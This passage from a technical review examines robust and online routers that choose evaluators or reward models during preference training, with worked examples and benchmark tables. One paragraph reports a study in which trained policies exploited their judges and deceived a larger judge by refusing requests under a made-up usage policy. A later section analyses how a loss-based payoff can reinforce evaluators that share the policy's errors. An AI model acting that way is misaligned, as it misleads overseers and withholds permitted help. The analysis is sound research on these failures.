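Suppose a batch has four pairs with rewards 1, 1, 1 and 0, and τ = 0.5. The formula gives each correct pair a weight of e⁻² = 0.135 and the failed pair a weight of 1. After the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the failed pair's weight rises from 25% to 71%, and each correct pair's falls from 25% to just under 10%. Training therefore concentrates on the failed pair, and the router's accuracy on the reweighted batch is 29% instead of 75%.

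Reweighting by cost works the same way. If the four pairs cost 1, 1, 1 and 5, the average is 2, which just meets a budget of 2. With τ = 2, the expensive pair's weight rises to 71% and the weighted average rises to 3.8, so the router must use reasoning less often even though it meets the budget on the original data.

### How the router and the cost penalty take turns

Training enforces the budget through a penalty λ, which acts as a price per unit of cost. Each round has three steps:

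1. Run the router on a batch and compute the weights w and v.
2. Update the router to increase Σ wᵢ·rᵢ − λ·Σ vᵢ·cᵢ, plus β times the entropy of its choices, a term that keeps it from becoming certain too early.
3. Raise λ if the weighted cost is over budget, and lower it, though never below zero, if the cost is under budget.

Suppose judging a pair costs 4 with reasoning and 1 without, λ is 0.1 and all pairs have equal weight. If only the reasoning mode would judge the pair correctly, reasoning adds 1 to the reward for an extra cost of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, so the router should choose it. If both modes would be right, reasoning adds no reward and the router should avoid it. If spending goes over budget and λ rises to 0.4, the extra cost becomes 1.2, and reasoning is no longer worth using even on a pair that only it would judge correctly. But if that pair's reward weight had tripled because the router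 kept failing on it, the gain would be 3 and the router should still choose reasoning.

Many failures give the router no information about accuracy, because both modes misjudge the pair and neither choice would earn the reward. The reward weight rises for these pairs too.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this process has a unique optimal router and that the distance to it, measured by KL divergence, is below a bound that shrinks by a constant factor each round. The proof assumes that costs never exceed a fixed maximum and that no cost weight exceeds K times its original value. It also assumes that averaging the probabilities of any two allowed routers gives another allowed router. Fixed-size neural networks generally don't satisfy this last assumption, though Zhang and colleagues say the result extends to them with an added error term. The proof also holds the worst-case weights fixed, whereas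 the algorithm recomputes them every round.

The guaranteed speed can be very low. The bound shrinks each round by the factor

( M²K² / (M²K² + 2β²) )²

With M = 10, K = 1 and the β of 0.005 used in the experiments, halving the bound takes about 690,000 rounds. Actual training may be much faster. The theorem is about reaching the best router for the training data and the chosen weights, not about accuracy on new queries.

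### Two tests with cheaper and costlier queries

Zhang and colleagues tested the two kinds of robustness separately by comparing two versions of the method with ACER, the version with no reweighting. RACER-R reweights only the rewards, and RACER-C reweights only the costs. The judge was Qwen3-4B, the budget was 2, and the test set was always OffsetBias, a collection of 8,504 preference pairs on which judging with reasoning costs 4.7 times as much as judging without it.

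In the first test, Zhang and colleagues trained the routers on Magpie Ultra, where reasoning costs 11.2 times as much as judging without it. A budget of 2 covers reasoning on about 10% of those pairs. The same rate on OffsetBias would cost about 1.4, leaving much of the budget unspent. All the routers stayed within budget, RACER-R was the most accurate, and lowering its temperature helped further. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to better use of the budget, so part of it may come from reasoning more often rather than choosing better pairs.

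In the second test, the routers were trained on WildGuardMix, where reasoning costs only 3.4 times as much as judging without it and the budget covers reasoning on about 42% of pairs. Using reasoning at the same rate on OffsetBias would cost about 2.5, a quarter over budget. RACER-C consistently stayed within budget but was less accurate than both RACER-R and ACER.

A developer who can collect some new queries has an easier way to control cost. They could run a few hundred pairs in both modes, measure the cost without labels, and adjust how often the router chooses reasoning. Accuracy is harder to monitor because measuring it requires labels.

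The developer also has to guess the direction of the shift. Zhang and colleagues recommend a low temperature for rewards if new queries are likely to be cheaper, a low temperature for costs if they are likely to be more expensive, and moderate values for both if the direction is unclear.

### The benchmark results don't isolate robustness

For the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained a four-layer network on 40,000 pairs, half from a general preference dataset and half from math and code datasets. They tested it on JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2, none of which they used in training. The rivals are three answer-routing methods, adapted to choose a mode for the judge. The table gives average accuracy for a budget of 4, with the cost in parentheses:

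| Judge | RACER | M-IRT | RouteLLM-MF | RouterBench-KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 72.2% (3.6) | 71.6% (3.4) | 69.4% (3.8) | 71.3% (2.6) |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.8% (3.4) | 84.3% (2.7) | 84.7% (3.4) | 84.1% (2.5) |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.0% (3.9) | 88.9% (3.4) | 88.2% (4.1) | 86.8% (2.6) |

RACER beat the strongest rival by 0.64, 1.10 and 1.06 points at the three sizes. The 1.10-point lead is the clearest comparison because both routers cost 3.4. At the other two sizes, RACER cost more than the rival, which could account for some of its lead.

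There is better evidence that reasoning only on selected pairs works. In a test with two Llama-based judges, RACER reached 79.4% at a cost of 2.05. Reasoning on randomly chosen pairs reached 73.0% at a cost of 2.44, and always reasoning reached 79.9% at a cost of 4.12.

None of these comparisons includes ACER, so they can't show whether robustness contributed to the gains. Training ACER with the same network, data and budget could test this. RACER also differs from the other routers in how it learns to trade accuracy against cost. For the benchmark runs, Zhang and colleagues switched off the cost reweighting and fixed the reward temperature at 1, which makes a failed pair count 2.7 times as much as a correct one.

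A theoretical result gives reason to expect only a small difference. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) proves that when each prediction is simply right or wrong, worst-case error over a KL set ranks models in the same order as ordinary error, until the worst case reaches 100%. For example, under RACER's formula at a temperature of 1, a router that is wrong on 20% of pairs has a reweighted error of 40%, and one wrong on 30% has a reweighted error of 54%. The theorem doesn't apply exactly to RACER, whose router outputs probabilities and has a budget, but it makes a large gain from reweighting the rewards less likely.

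The same argument shows that this kind of robustness doesn't prevent errors from concentrating in one domain. Suppose one router misjudges 20 pairs out of 100, all of them about tax, and another misjudges 21 scattered pairs. The worst-case score ranks the first router higher, although its errors would do more harm in training. Group DRO, a variant that minimizes the error in the domain where it is highest, would rank the second higher, but the developer would have to label the domains.

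Zhang and colleagues measure only how often the verdicts are right and don't train a policy with them. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, show again that accuracy can be a poor guide to how well an evaluator trains a policy. They fine-tuned judges with and without reasoning to imitate a larger judge, which brought the two kinds much closer in accuracy. Policies trained with the non-reasoning judges learned to exploit them, and the larger judge's scores for those policies fell. Policies trained with the reasoning judges earned high scores from the larger judge, but partly by deceiving it. They refused requests, cited a usage policy they had made up, and declared the refusal appropriate.

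### Why reweighting can't cover a new domain

RACER's worst case contains only pairs already in the training data. In the earlier example, the training data is 90% chat and 10% math. A shift to 60% chat and 40% math has a KL divergence of 0.6·log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4·log(0.4/0.1) = 0.31, so any δ above that covers it. A shift to math alone requires a δ of log 10 = 2.3. No δ is large enough to cover queries about law, because their share of the training data is zero and multiplying zero by any weight still gives zero. *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) states that, in general, a KL set around observed data allows no probability outside that data.

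RACER therefore guards against a changed mix of known cases but can't represent a domain missing from training. Zhang and colleagues added the 20,000 math and code pairs because the general dataset had too few examples of that kind. Their benchmarks contain a lot of math, code, chat and safety, and they didn't hold out a whole domain, so the results can't show how RACER handles a new one.

*SeLMRoute* (2026) tests an answer router this way. The router represents each query by general properties, such as how much exactness or mathematical reasoning it requires, which can carry over to a domain left out of training. But its accuracy there was 65.4%, below the 67.3% of a router using an ordinary text encoder. Even though the router could recognize what a new query required, it still needed evidence of how the models perform on such queries.

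Reweighting may change little even for known domains. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) studied models with more parameters than training examples, which can fit every example however the examples are weighted. For linear models and very wide networks, they prove that training with and without weights produces almost the same model if training runs long enough and regularization is weak. This result may not apply to RACER, because RACER keeps the checkpoint that does best on validation data and because a tight budget prevents it from using reasoning everywhere it would help. The weights can then affect which pairs get reasoning.

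Zhang and colleagues warn that too large a set of possible shifts makes routing overly conservative, so the router stays within budget but uses reasoning too little. Suppose judging a pair costs 10 with reasoning and 1 without, the budget is an average of 4, and a router uses reasoning on exactly the 30% of pairs that need it. The average cost is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7, which is within budget. But with a δ of 1.2, the set includes a shift that puts all the weight on those pairs, which raises the average cost to 10. To meet the budget under that shift, the router could use reasoning on only a third of the pairs that need it.

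Other kinds of robustness avoid some of these limits. A set based on Wasserstein distance, which measures how far examples would have to move to turn one dataset into another, can include inputs that weren't in the training data. But it mainly covers inputs close to known ones, and the tests of answer routers on held-out families showed that a similar query can be a poor guide. Zhang and colleagues leave other sets to future work.

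*Robust Batch-Level Query Routing for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an answer router that guards against errors in its own predictions by ranking each model by the lower end of its probable quality range. If one model's predicted quality is 0.80 but could be as low as 0.65, and another's is 0.75 but no lower than 0.72, the router ranks the second higher. An evaluator router could use the same rule to avoid a specialist whose accuracy on a new domain is uncertain, but only if the predicted range widens on unfamiliar queries.

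## Updating the router while the model trains

An online router learns from the inputs that arrive while the model trains, so it could in principle adapt to a domain or response style that nobody foresaw, whereas robust training requires anticipating the shift. But the new responses are unlabeled, which makes it difficult to find a signal for training the router.

### Why a fixed router goes stale

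Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) explain in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* how a reward model becomes outdated as the policy changes. Developers usually train the reward model on comparisons of the starting policy's responses. The model can't match human preferences everywhere, so training finds the parameters that best fit those responses. Once the policy's responses change, other parameters would fit better, and collecting more comparisons of the old responses doesn't help. The same argument applies to an offline router, whose weights are a best fit to old preference pairs.

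Collecting fresh human comparisons would fix this, but it is slow and expensive. Ackermann and colleagues reweight the old comparisons instead and retrain the reward model at intervals. Each pair counts in proportion to

π(w|x)·π(l|x) / ( π₀(w|x)·π₀(l|x) )

so if the current policy is twice as likely as the starting one to write each response, the pair counts four times. This produced better policies for summarization and chat without new labels. It would be harder to apply to Wu and Lu's router, which learned from existing datasets and not from the starting policy's own responses.

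### Seeing only one evaluator's result

Both published online routers for reward models treat the choice of evaluator as a contextual bandit problem. At each step, the router takes a description of a prompt or preference pair (the context), chooses an evaluator and receives a payoff for that evaluator alone. The payoff is a number meant to measure how useful the evaluator's labels were. Papers often call it a reward, but it is separate from the scores that evaluators give to responses.

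Developers train an offline router on pairs that they have run through every reward model. A bandit gets feedback only on the evaluator it picks, so it has to explore by sometimes picking one that looks worse to collect more data on it. Exploration has a downside because the policy trains on the resulting labels, which may be worse.

The idea of updating a router during training is older than current language models. *DORB* (2020) describes a bandit that switches between reward functions as the model trains and is rewarded according to the model's performance on validation data. Later systems use the training loss instead, which takes less compute to obtain.

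### LASeR

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *LASeR*, choose one reward model for each batch of 16 prompts. They presented the method at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. LASeR runs the prompts through the policy, takes the hidden state at each prompt's last token and averages these into a context c. A bandit algorithm called LinUCB then gives each reward model k the score

c·θₖ + α·√( cᵀ Aₖ⁻¹ c )

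and LASeR uses the one with the highest score. The first term is the predicted payoff. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which is large if LASeR has rarely used reward model k on similar batches, and α sets its weight. After the policy trains on the batch, the chosen model's numbers change:

Aₖ ← Aₖ + c·cᵀ,  bₖ ← bₖ + payoff·c,  θₖ = Aₖ⁻¹·bₖ

Suppose the context is always 1, α is 1, and each reward model starts with A = 1 and b = 0. Reward model F has labeled nine batches with an average payoff of 0.6, so A = 10, θ = 0.54 and the bonus is 0.32, for a score of 0.86. Reward model G has labeled one batch with a payoff of 0.5, so A = 2, θ = 0.25 and the bonus is 0.71, for a score of 0.96. LinUCB picks G because G has labeled fewer batches and so has a larger bonus. If G keeps earning 0.5, LinUCB uses it for the next three batches and then returns to F.

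The payoff is the negative of the training loss on the batch, computed after the policy has trained on it. LASeR rescales the payoff so that the 20th percentile of past values becomes 0 and the 80th becomes 1. Nguyen and colleagues reason that a low loss means the policy has learned to separate preferred responses from rejected ones, which should happen when the labels are informative and consistent.

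They trained Llama-3-8B with a pool of four 7-billion-parameter reward models. The table gives accuracy in % on StrategyQA (commonsense questions), GSM8K and MMLU:

| Method | StrategyQA | GSM8K | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 80.41 | 69.43 | 65.66 | 71.83 |
| Classifier trained on labeled pairs | 83.13 | 72.73 | 67.96 | 74.60 |
| Random reward model for each batch | 84.37 | 71.99 | 67.85 | 74.74 |
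| Best single reward model, chosen in advance | 84.29 | 73.16 | 67.15 | 74.87 |
| Best single reward model, in hindsight | 84.79 | 73.07 | 67.53 | 75.13 |
| Pairs on which the reward models agree most | 84.03 | 73.85 | 68.35 | 75.41 |
| LASeR | 85.96 | 74.75 | 68.24 | 76.32 |
| LASeR, bandit trained on other data and frozen | 85.78 | 74.58 | 68.37 | 76.24 |
| LASeR, bandit that ignores the prompts | 85.58 | 75.04 | 68.56 | 76.39 |

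LASeR beat even the single reward model that turned out to be best. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated the training five times, LASeR averaged 74.95 on GSM8K (standard deviation 0.27), against 73.10 (0.22) for the reward model chosen in advance. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations, the policy trained with LASeR won 56% of comparisons with the policy trained on the reward model chosen in advance, and 73% with one trained on the average of all four scores. Training with LASeR also took half as long as training on the average.

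The last two rows of the table are evidence against the usual explanation for these gains. Nguyen and colleagues froze a bandit that had been trained on WildChat and used it to train a new policy on the reasoning tasks. The average was 76.24, almost the same as with updates, so continuous adaptation to the policy had no measurable benefit here. Exp3, a bandit that ignores the context, did just as well as LinUCB. On these datasets, LASeR seems to have gained by finding a good mix of reward models for the whole task rather than by matching reward models to prompts.

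Context probably mattered more on WildChat, which mixes creative writing, math and other kinds of request. The bandit used the Qwen reward model about half the time on math, where that model is strong, but chose two others more often for creative writing, where it is weak. The bandit learned this without any labels, which is the best evidence that the training loss can reveal a specialist. However, Nguyen and colleagues made the task easier by sorting the prompts with a classifier and filling each batch from one category.

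### Thompson sampling in BayesianRouter

When Wu and Lu used LinUCB, it often settled on a single reward model after a few batches. They suspect that it had too few observations and that the contexts were too similar. Averaging 16 shuffled prompts would make the contexts even more similar, because the average hides most of the differences between the prompts.

The online stage of BayesianRouter therefore chooses a reward model for each pair, and it explores by Thompson sampling, which uses random draws instead of a bonus. For each reward model, the router keeps a Gaussian distribution over a weight vector w, with mean μ and covariance V. The predicted payoff on a pair is h·w, where h is the same description of the prompt and both responses that the offline router uses. For every pair, the router draws one w from each distribution and picks the reward model with the highest h·w. That reward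 model labels the pair, the policy trains on the labeled pair, and the DPO loss determines the payoff.

The router then updates its belief about each reward model it used:

V_new = ( V⁻¹ + H/σ² )⁻¹

μ_new = V_new · ( V⁻¹·μ + s/σ² )

H is the sum of h·hᵀ over the pairs that the reward model labeled, s is the sum of payoff·h over the same pairs, and σ² is the variance of the payoff noise. Beliefs about unused reward models don't change.

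In one dimension, suppose the prior mean is 0.5, the prior variance and noise variance are both 1, the input is 1 and the payoff is 0.9. Then

V_new = 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5

μ_new = 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.9) = 0.7

The update weights the old mean and the payoff equally, so the new mean is halfway between them. If a second reward model still has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1, the first one gets the higher random draw about 56% of the time, so the router keeps trying both. If both variances were 0.02, the first would get the higher draw 84% of the time.

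Wu and Lu connect the two stages by using the offline router's learned vectors as the prior means, and they set the prior variance to 0.02 instead of 1 to give the offline training more weight. With that variance, the same payoff of 0.9 would move the mean only from 0.5 to 0.508, and 50 such observations would carry as much weight as the prior.

This connection has a weakness that Wu and Lu don't discuss. The online stage treats each offline ability score as a predicted payoff between 0 and 1, but the absolute level of those scores is arbitrary. If the best reward model for a pair starts with a score of 1.2, even the maximum payoff of 1 lowers its mean to 1.196, while the unused reward models keep their scores. Repeated use would shrink its lead no matter how well it did. Adding a constant to the offline scores so that they match typical payoffs would avoid this.

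### What the online stage adds

Wu and Lu trained one policy for the three chat tests and separate ones for GSM8K and MMLU. The chat columns give win rates against the starting model, and the other two give accuracy (all in %):

| Method | AlpacaEval-2 | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BayesianRouter | 63.23 | 58.75 | 66.20 | 75.66 | 57.39 |
| Without online updates | 61.61 | 57.50 | 64.40 | 74.68 | 56.85 |
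| Without the offline prior | 60.99 | 53.75 | 63.20 | 74.37 | 56.64 |
| Best single reward model, in hindsight | 61.86 | 56.25 | 64.80 | 74.53 | 57.03 |
| Majority vote | 60.75 | 53.75 | 63.40 | 74.22 | 56.71 |
| LASeR | 60.50 | 51.25 | 62.40 | 74.00 | 56.35 |
| Random router | 58.39 | 52.50 | 61.20 | 73.46 | 56.07 |

The full method scores highest on every test, but by small margins. Its lead over the version without online updates is 13 of the 1,319 problems on GSM8K and one of the 80 conversations on MT-Bench. On AlpacaEval-2 the lead is 1.62 points, about the size of the standard error. Wu and Lu report one score per method in this table, with no repeated runs or error bars. The consistent lead is still some evidence for the full method, because if it and its two partial versions were equally good, it would come first in all three training runs at most about one time in 27.

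Removing the offline prior hurt more than removing the online updates on all five tests. Nguyen and colleagues found the opposite. Their classifier trained on labeled pairs did worse than their bandit and slightly worse than random choice. The amount of data may explain this. The classifier learned from about 2,400 examples, while Wu and Lu's offline router learned from 50,402 pairs. LASeR also had more chances to learn in its own paper. It made about 4,200 choices on GSM8K there, over ten passes through the data, compared with about 470 in Wu and Lu's single pass.

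The way the two stages are combined also seems to matter. When Wu and Lu averaged the outputs of separate offline and online routers, the policy scored 61.12 on AlpacaEval-2 and 74.37 on GSM8K, lower than with the offline router alone.

These results don't show why the online stage helps. It could be keeping up with the policy as it changes, correcting errors that the offline router had from the start, or simply varying the reward models. Wu and Lu could test the first explanation by freezing the online stage halfway through training. If the policy ended up just as good, the gain would not have come from keeping up with its later changes.

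### When the payoff rewards agreement

Both online routers use a low training loss as a sign of a good evaluator. But the DPO loss depends only on the label and the policy's scaled margin, not on which response is better. The scaled margin is β times the difference in how far the policy has moved toward each response since training began. If the policy favors a response by a scaled margin of 0.4, the loss is −log σ(0.4) = 0.513 for a label that agrees and −log σ(−0.4) = 0.913 for a label that disagrees. The difference between the two losses always equals the scaled margin.

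At the first step, the policy is identical to its frozen copy, so every margin is zero. The loss is 0.693 for either label and gives no information about the reward models. Margins become nonzero only because training on earlier labels changes the policy. The loss therefore favors reward models that agree with those earlier labels, and this bias can reinforce itself.

Suppose the policy has learned to favor the more confident response on tax questions, by a margin of 0.4 on every pair, but that response is correct only 40% of the time. Evaluator A always picks the more confident response, while evaluator B always picks the correct one.

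| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 40% | 100% |
| Average loss at a margin of 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Average loss at a margin of 1.0 | 0.31 | 0.91 |

The router earns a higher payoff from A. As it uses A more, A's labels widen the policy's margin, and A's advantage grows.

Wu and Lu's normalization doesn't remove this effect. They subtract each pair's loss from the average loss of its batch, then rescale the result to between 0 and 1 using past values. In a batch of two pairs, if the agreeing label has a loss of 0.513 and the disagreeing one 0.913, they get +0.2 and −0.2 before rescaling.

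It might help to compute the loss after the policy has trained on the label, as Nguyen and colleagues do, because training pulls the policy toward the label even when the two disagree. Wu and Lu call it the training loss of the pair in their appendix but don't specify whether they compute it before or after the update. The timing makes little difference when updates are small. If an update moves the margin by a tenth of the push from the DPO gradient, the two losses become 0.50 and 0.88, and the gap shrinks only from 0.40 to 0.38.

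Nguyen and colleagues warn of a version of this problem in which the bandit unduly favors a reward model built on the same base model as the policy. Favoring such a model can be justified, since Malik and colleagues found that reward models built on a different base often failed to improve the policy. But the loss can't show whether a reward model suits the policy or shares its errors.

Wu and Lu defend the signal with two arguments. First, they expect a flattering reward model to keep its loss low only on a narrow range of responses, so exploration with other reward models should soon move the policy out of that range and raise the loss sharply. This is plausible if the other reward models are better and the router keeps using them, but a prior variance of 0.02 allows little exploration. Second, they argue that good reward models are more consistent and therefore produce lower losses over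 time. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) offers some support, reporting that noisy preference labels are associated with high loss when a reward model trains on them. But this applies only to scattered errors. An evaluator that always prefers the longer response makes consistent errors, which give the policy a simple rule to follow, so the loss soon falls.

Wu and Lu's experiments show that the signal can work in a favorable setting. In their replay of labeled pairs from RewardBench 2, the online router without a prior labeled 85.68% correctly, about 35 more pairs than random choice but 58 fewer than the best single reward model in hindsight. A variant of the payoff raised this to 87.72%, two pairs more than the best single reward model. The variant ran all four reward models on each pair and gave the router a payoff of 1 if the chosen model's loss was no higher than the average of the four.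 Because a pair has only two possible labels, the router received this payoff whenever the chosen model agreed with the policy or all four models agreed with each other.

Agreement with the policy was a good guide here because most labels were right. Even a random choice among the four reward models is correct on 84% of these pairs, so a policy trained on their labels tends to move toward the better response. An offline prior also helps by making the early labels more accurate. The risk is greatest in a new domain where the prior is wrong and most of the reward models share an error, because the policy learns that error and the payoff then reinforces it.

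Adding online updates to the prior raised label accuracy in the replay only from 87.92% to 88.23%. In a separate test, Wu and Lu got a larger gain without online updates by freezing the offline router's encoder and training a new linear layer on top, which averaged 88.35% on unfamiliar pairs over three runs. Neither paper tests the feedback problem directly, which would involve adding a reward model that always agrees with the policy to the pool and tracking how often the router picks it.

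### Audited labels as feedback

A payoff based on correctness needs labels from outside the training loop. A developer could draw a random sample of the current policy's preference pairs and have people label them, or use a verifier for math or code. Running every evaluator on the labeled pairs would then show which evaluators were right. On those pairs, the router would learn about the whole pool, as in offline training, instead of only the evaluator it chose, as in a bandit setup.

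The sample has to be random. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) presents a method that combines judges' verdicts with randomized human audits to estimate what people would say. Its estimates stayed valid when the judges were biased, when their errors were highly correlated, and when all of them failed together on about 8% of cases. That validity depends on the random audits, and better judges only reduce the number of human labels needed. The tests used 500 to 1,500 human labels, or 5% to 15% of the data.

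The number of labels an audit needs depends on how small a difference the router has to detect. Wu and Lu's chat run has 20,000 prompts and about 80,000 pairs, so auditing 1% of the pairs takes 800 labels. If two evaluators disagree on 20% of the pairs in a domain and one is 10 points more accurate, about 76 labels make that difference twice its standard error. If they disagree on 15% and differ by three points, reaching the same ratio takes about 660 labels. An audit can therefore catch an evaluator that fails badly in a new domain, but choosing between two good ones takes many more labels. A domain that supplies only 2% of the pairs would get about 16 of the 800 labels in a random sample, so a developer should sample unfamiliar domains more heavily and correct for the oversampling in any overall estimate.

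Audited labels have their own errors. *AURA* (2026), which describes a method for checking a judge selectively as evidence accumulates, notes that human preference labels vary because annotators weigh factuality, completeness and style differently. Audits can still be used to correct the training signal rather than replace it. For answer routers, *Meta-Router* (Zhang et al.) uses gold-standard labels to estimate and correct the bias in more plentiful preference data. An evaluator router could similarly measure how much the training loss overstates each evaluator's quality on audited pairs, then subtract that amount on unaudited pairs.

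One result counts against this proposal. Nguyen and colleagues replaced LASeR's payoff with the true accuracy of the preferred responses minus that of the rejected ones. The average over the three reasoning tasks fell from 76.32 to 73.87. On MMLU the policy scored 65.46, slightly below its accuracy before preference training. One explanation is that this payoff is zero whenever both responses are right or both are wrong. If each response is independently right 75% of the time, 62.5% of pairs provide no information about the evaluator. Audits could avoid this by using only pairs in which one response is clearly better. But the result may also mean that the policy doesn't always learn most from correct labels. No published experiment has tried audited labels in an evaluator router.

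### Forgetting old evidence

BayesianRouter's update gives every observation the same weight, however old it is. Its estimates become steadily more certain, which makes sense only if each evaluator's accuracy stays constant. Suppose a reward model has labeled 1,000 pairs with an average payoff of 0.6, and a prior with the same average counts as 50 more. If the policy's style then changes and the payoff drops to 0.3, the estimate will take another 1,050 pairs to fall halfway, to 0.45.

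*ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026), an answer router, speeds this up by multiplying the old statistics by a factor γ at each step, so an observation from t steps ago has weight γᵗ. With γ = 0.997, the weight halves every 231 steps. If the router in the example had used this rule and picked the same reward model every time, the estimate would have fallen halfway in 231 pairs instead of 1,050.

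Forgetting also applies to the offline prior. After 1,000 steps at this rate, only 5% of the prior's weight remains, and in Wu and Lu's experiments the prior was the more valuable part. A developer could discount only the online observations and keep the prior at full weight, which would be reasonable unless the new inputs are so unfamiliar that the prior is misleading.

Under bandit feedback, a router also can't detect improvement in an evaluator it has stopped using. Taberner-Miller's router increases its uncertainty about any model it hasn't used for a while, up to a limit, so that it eventually tries the model again. It also stores each query's context, which lets it learn from human labels that arrive hours later. An evaluator router with audits would need to store context too, since people label more slowly than the policy trains.

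Forgetting old evidence faster helps the router follow real changes in the evaluators' accuracy if the payoff measures correctness. If the payoff instead measures agreement with the policy, faster forgetting discards the evidence from early in training, before the policy drifted, and the router follows the policy's new errors sooner.
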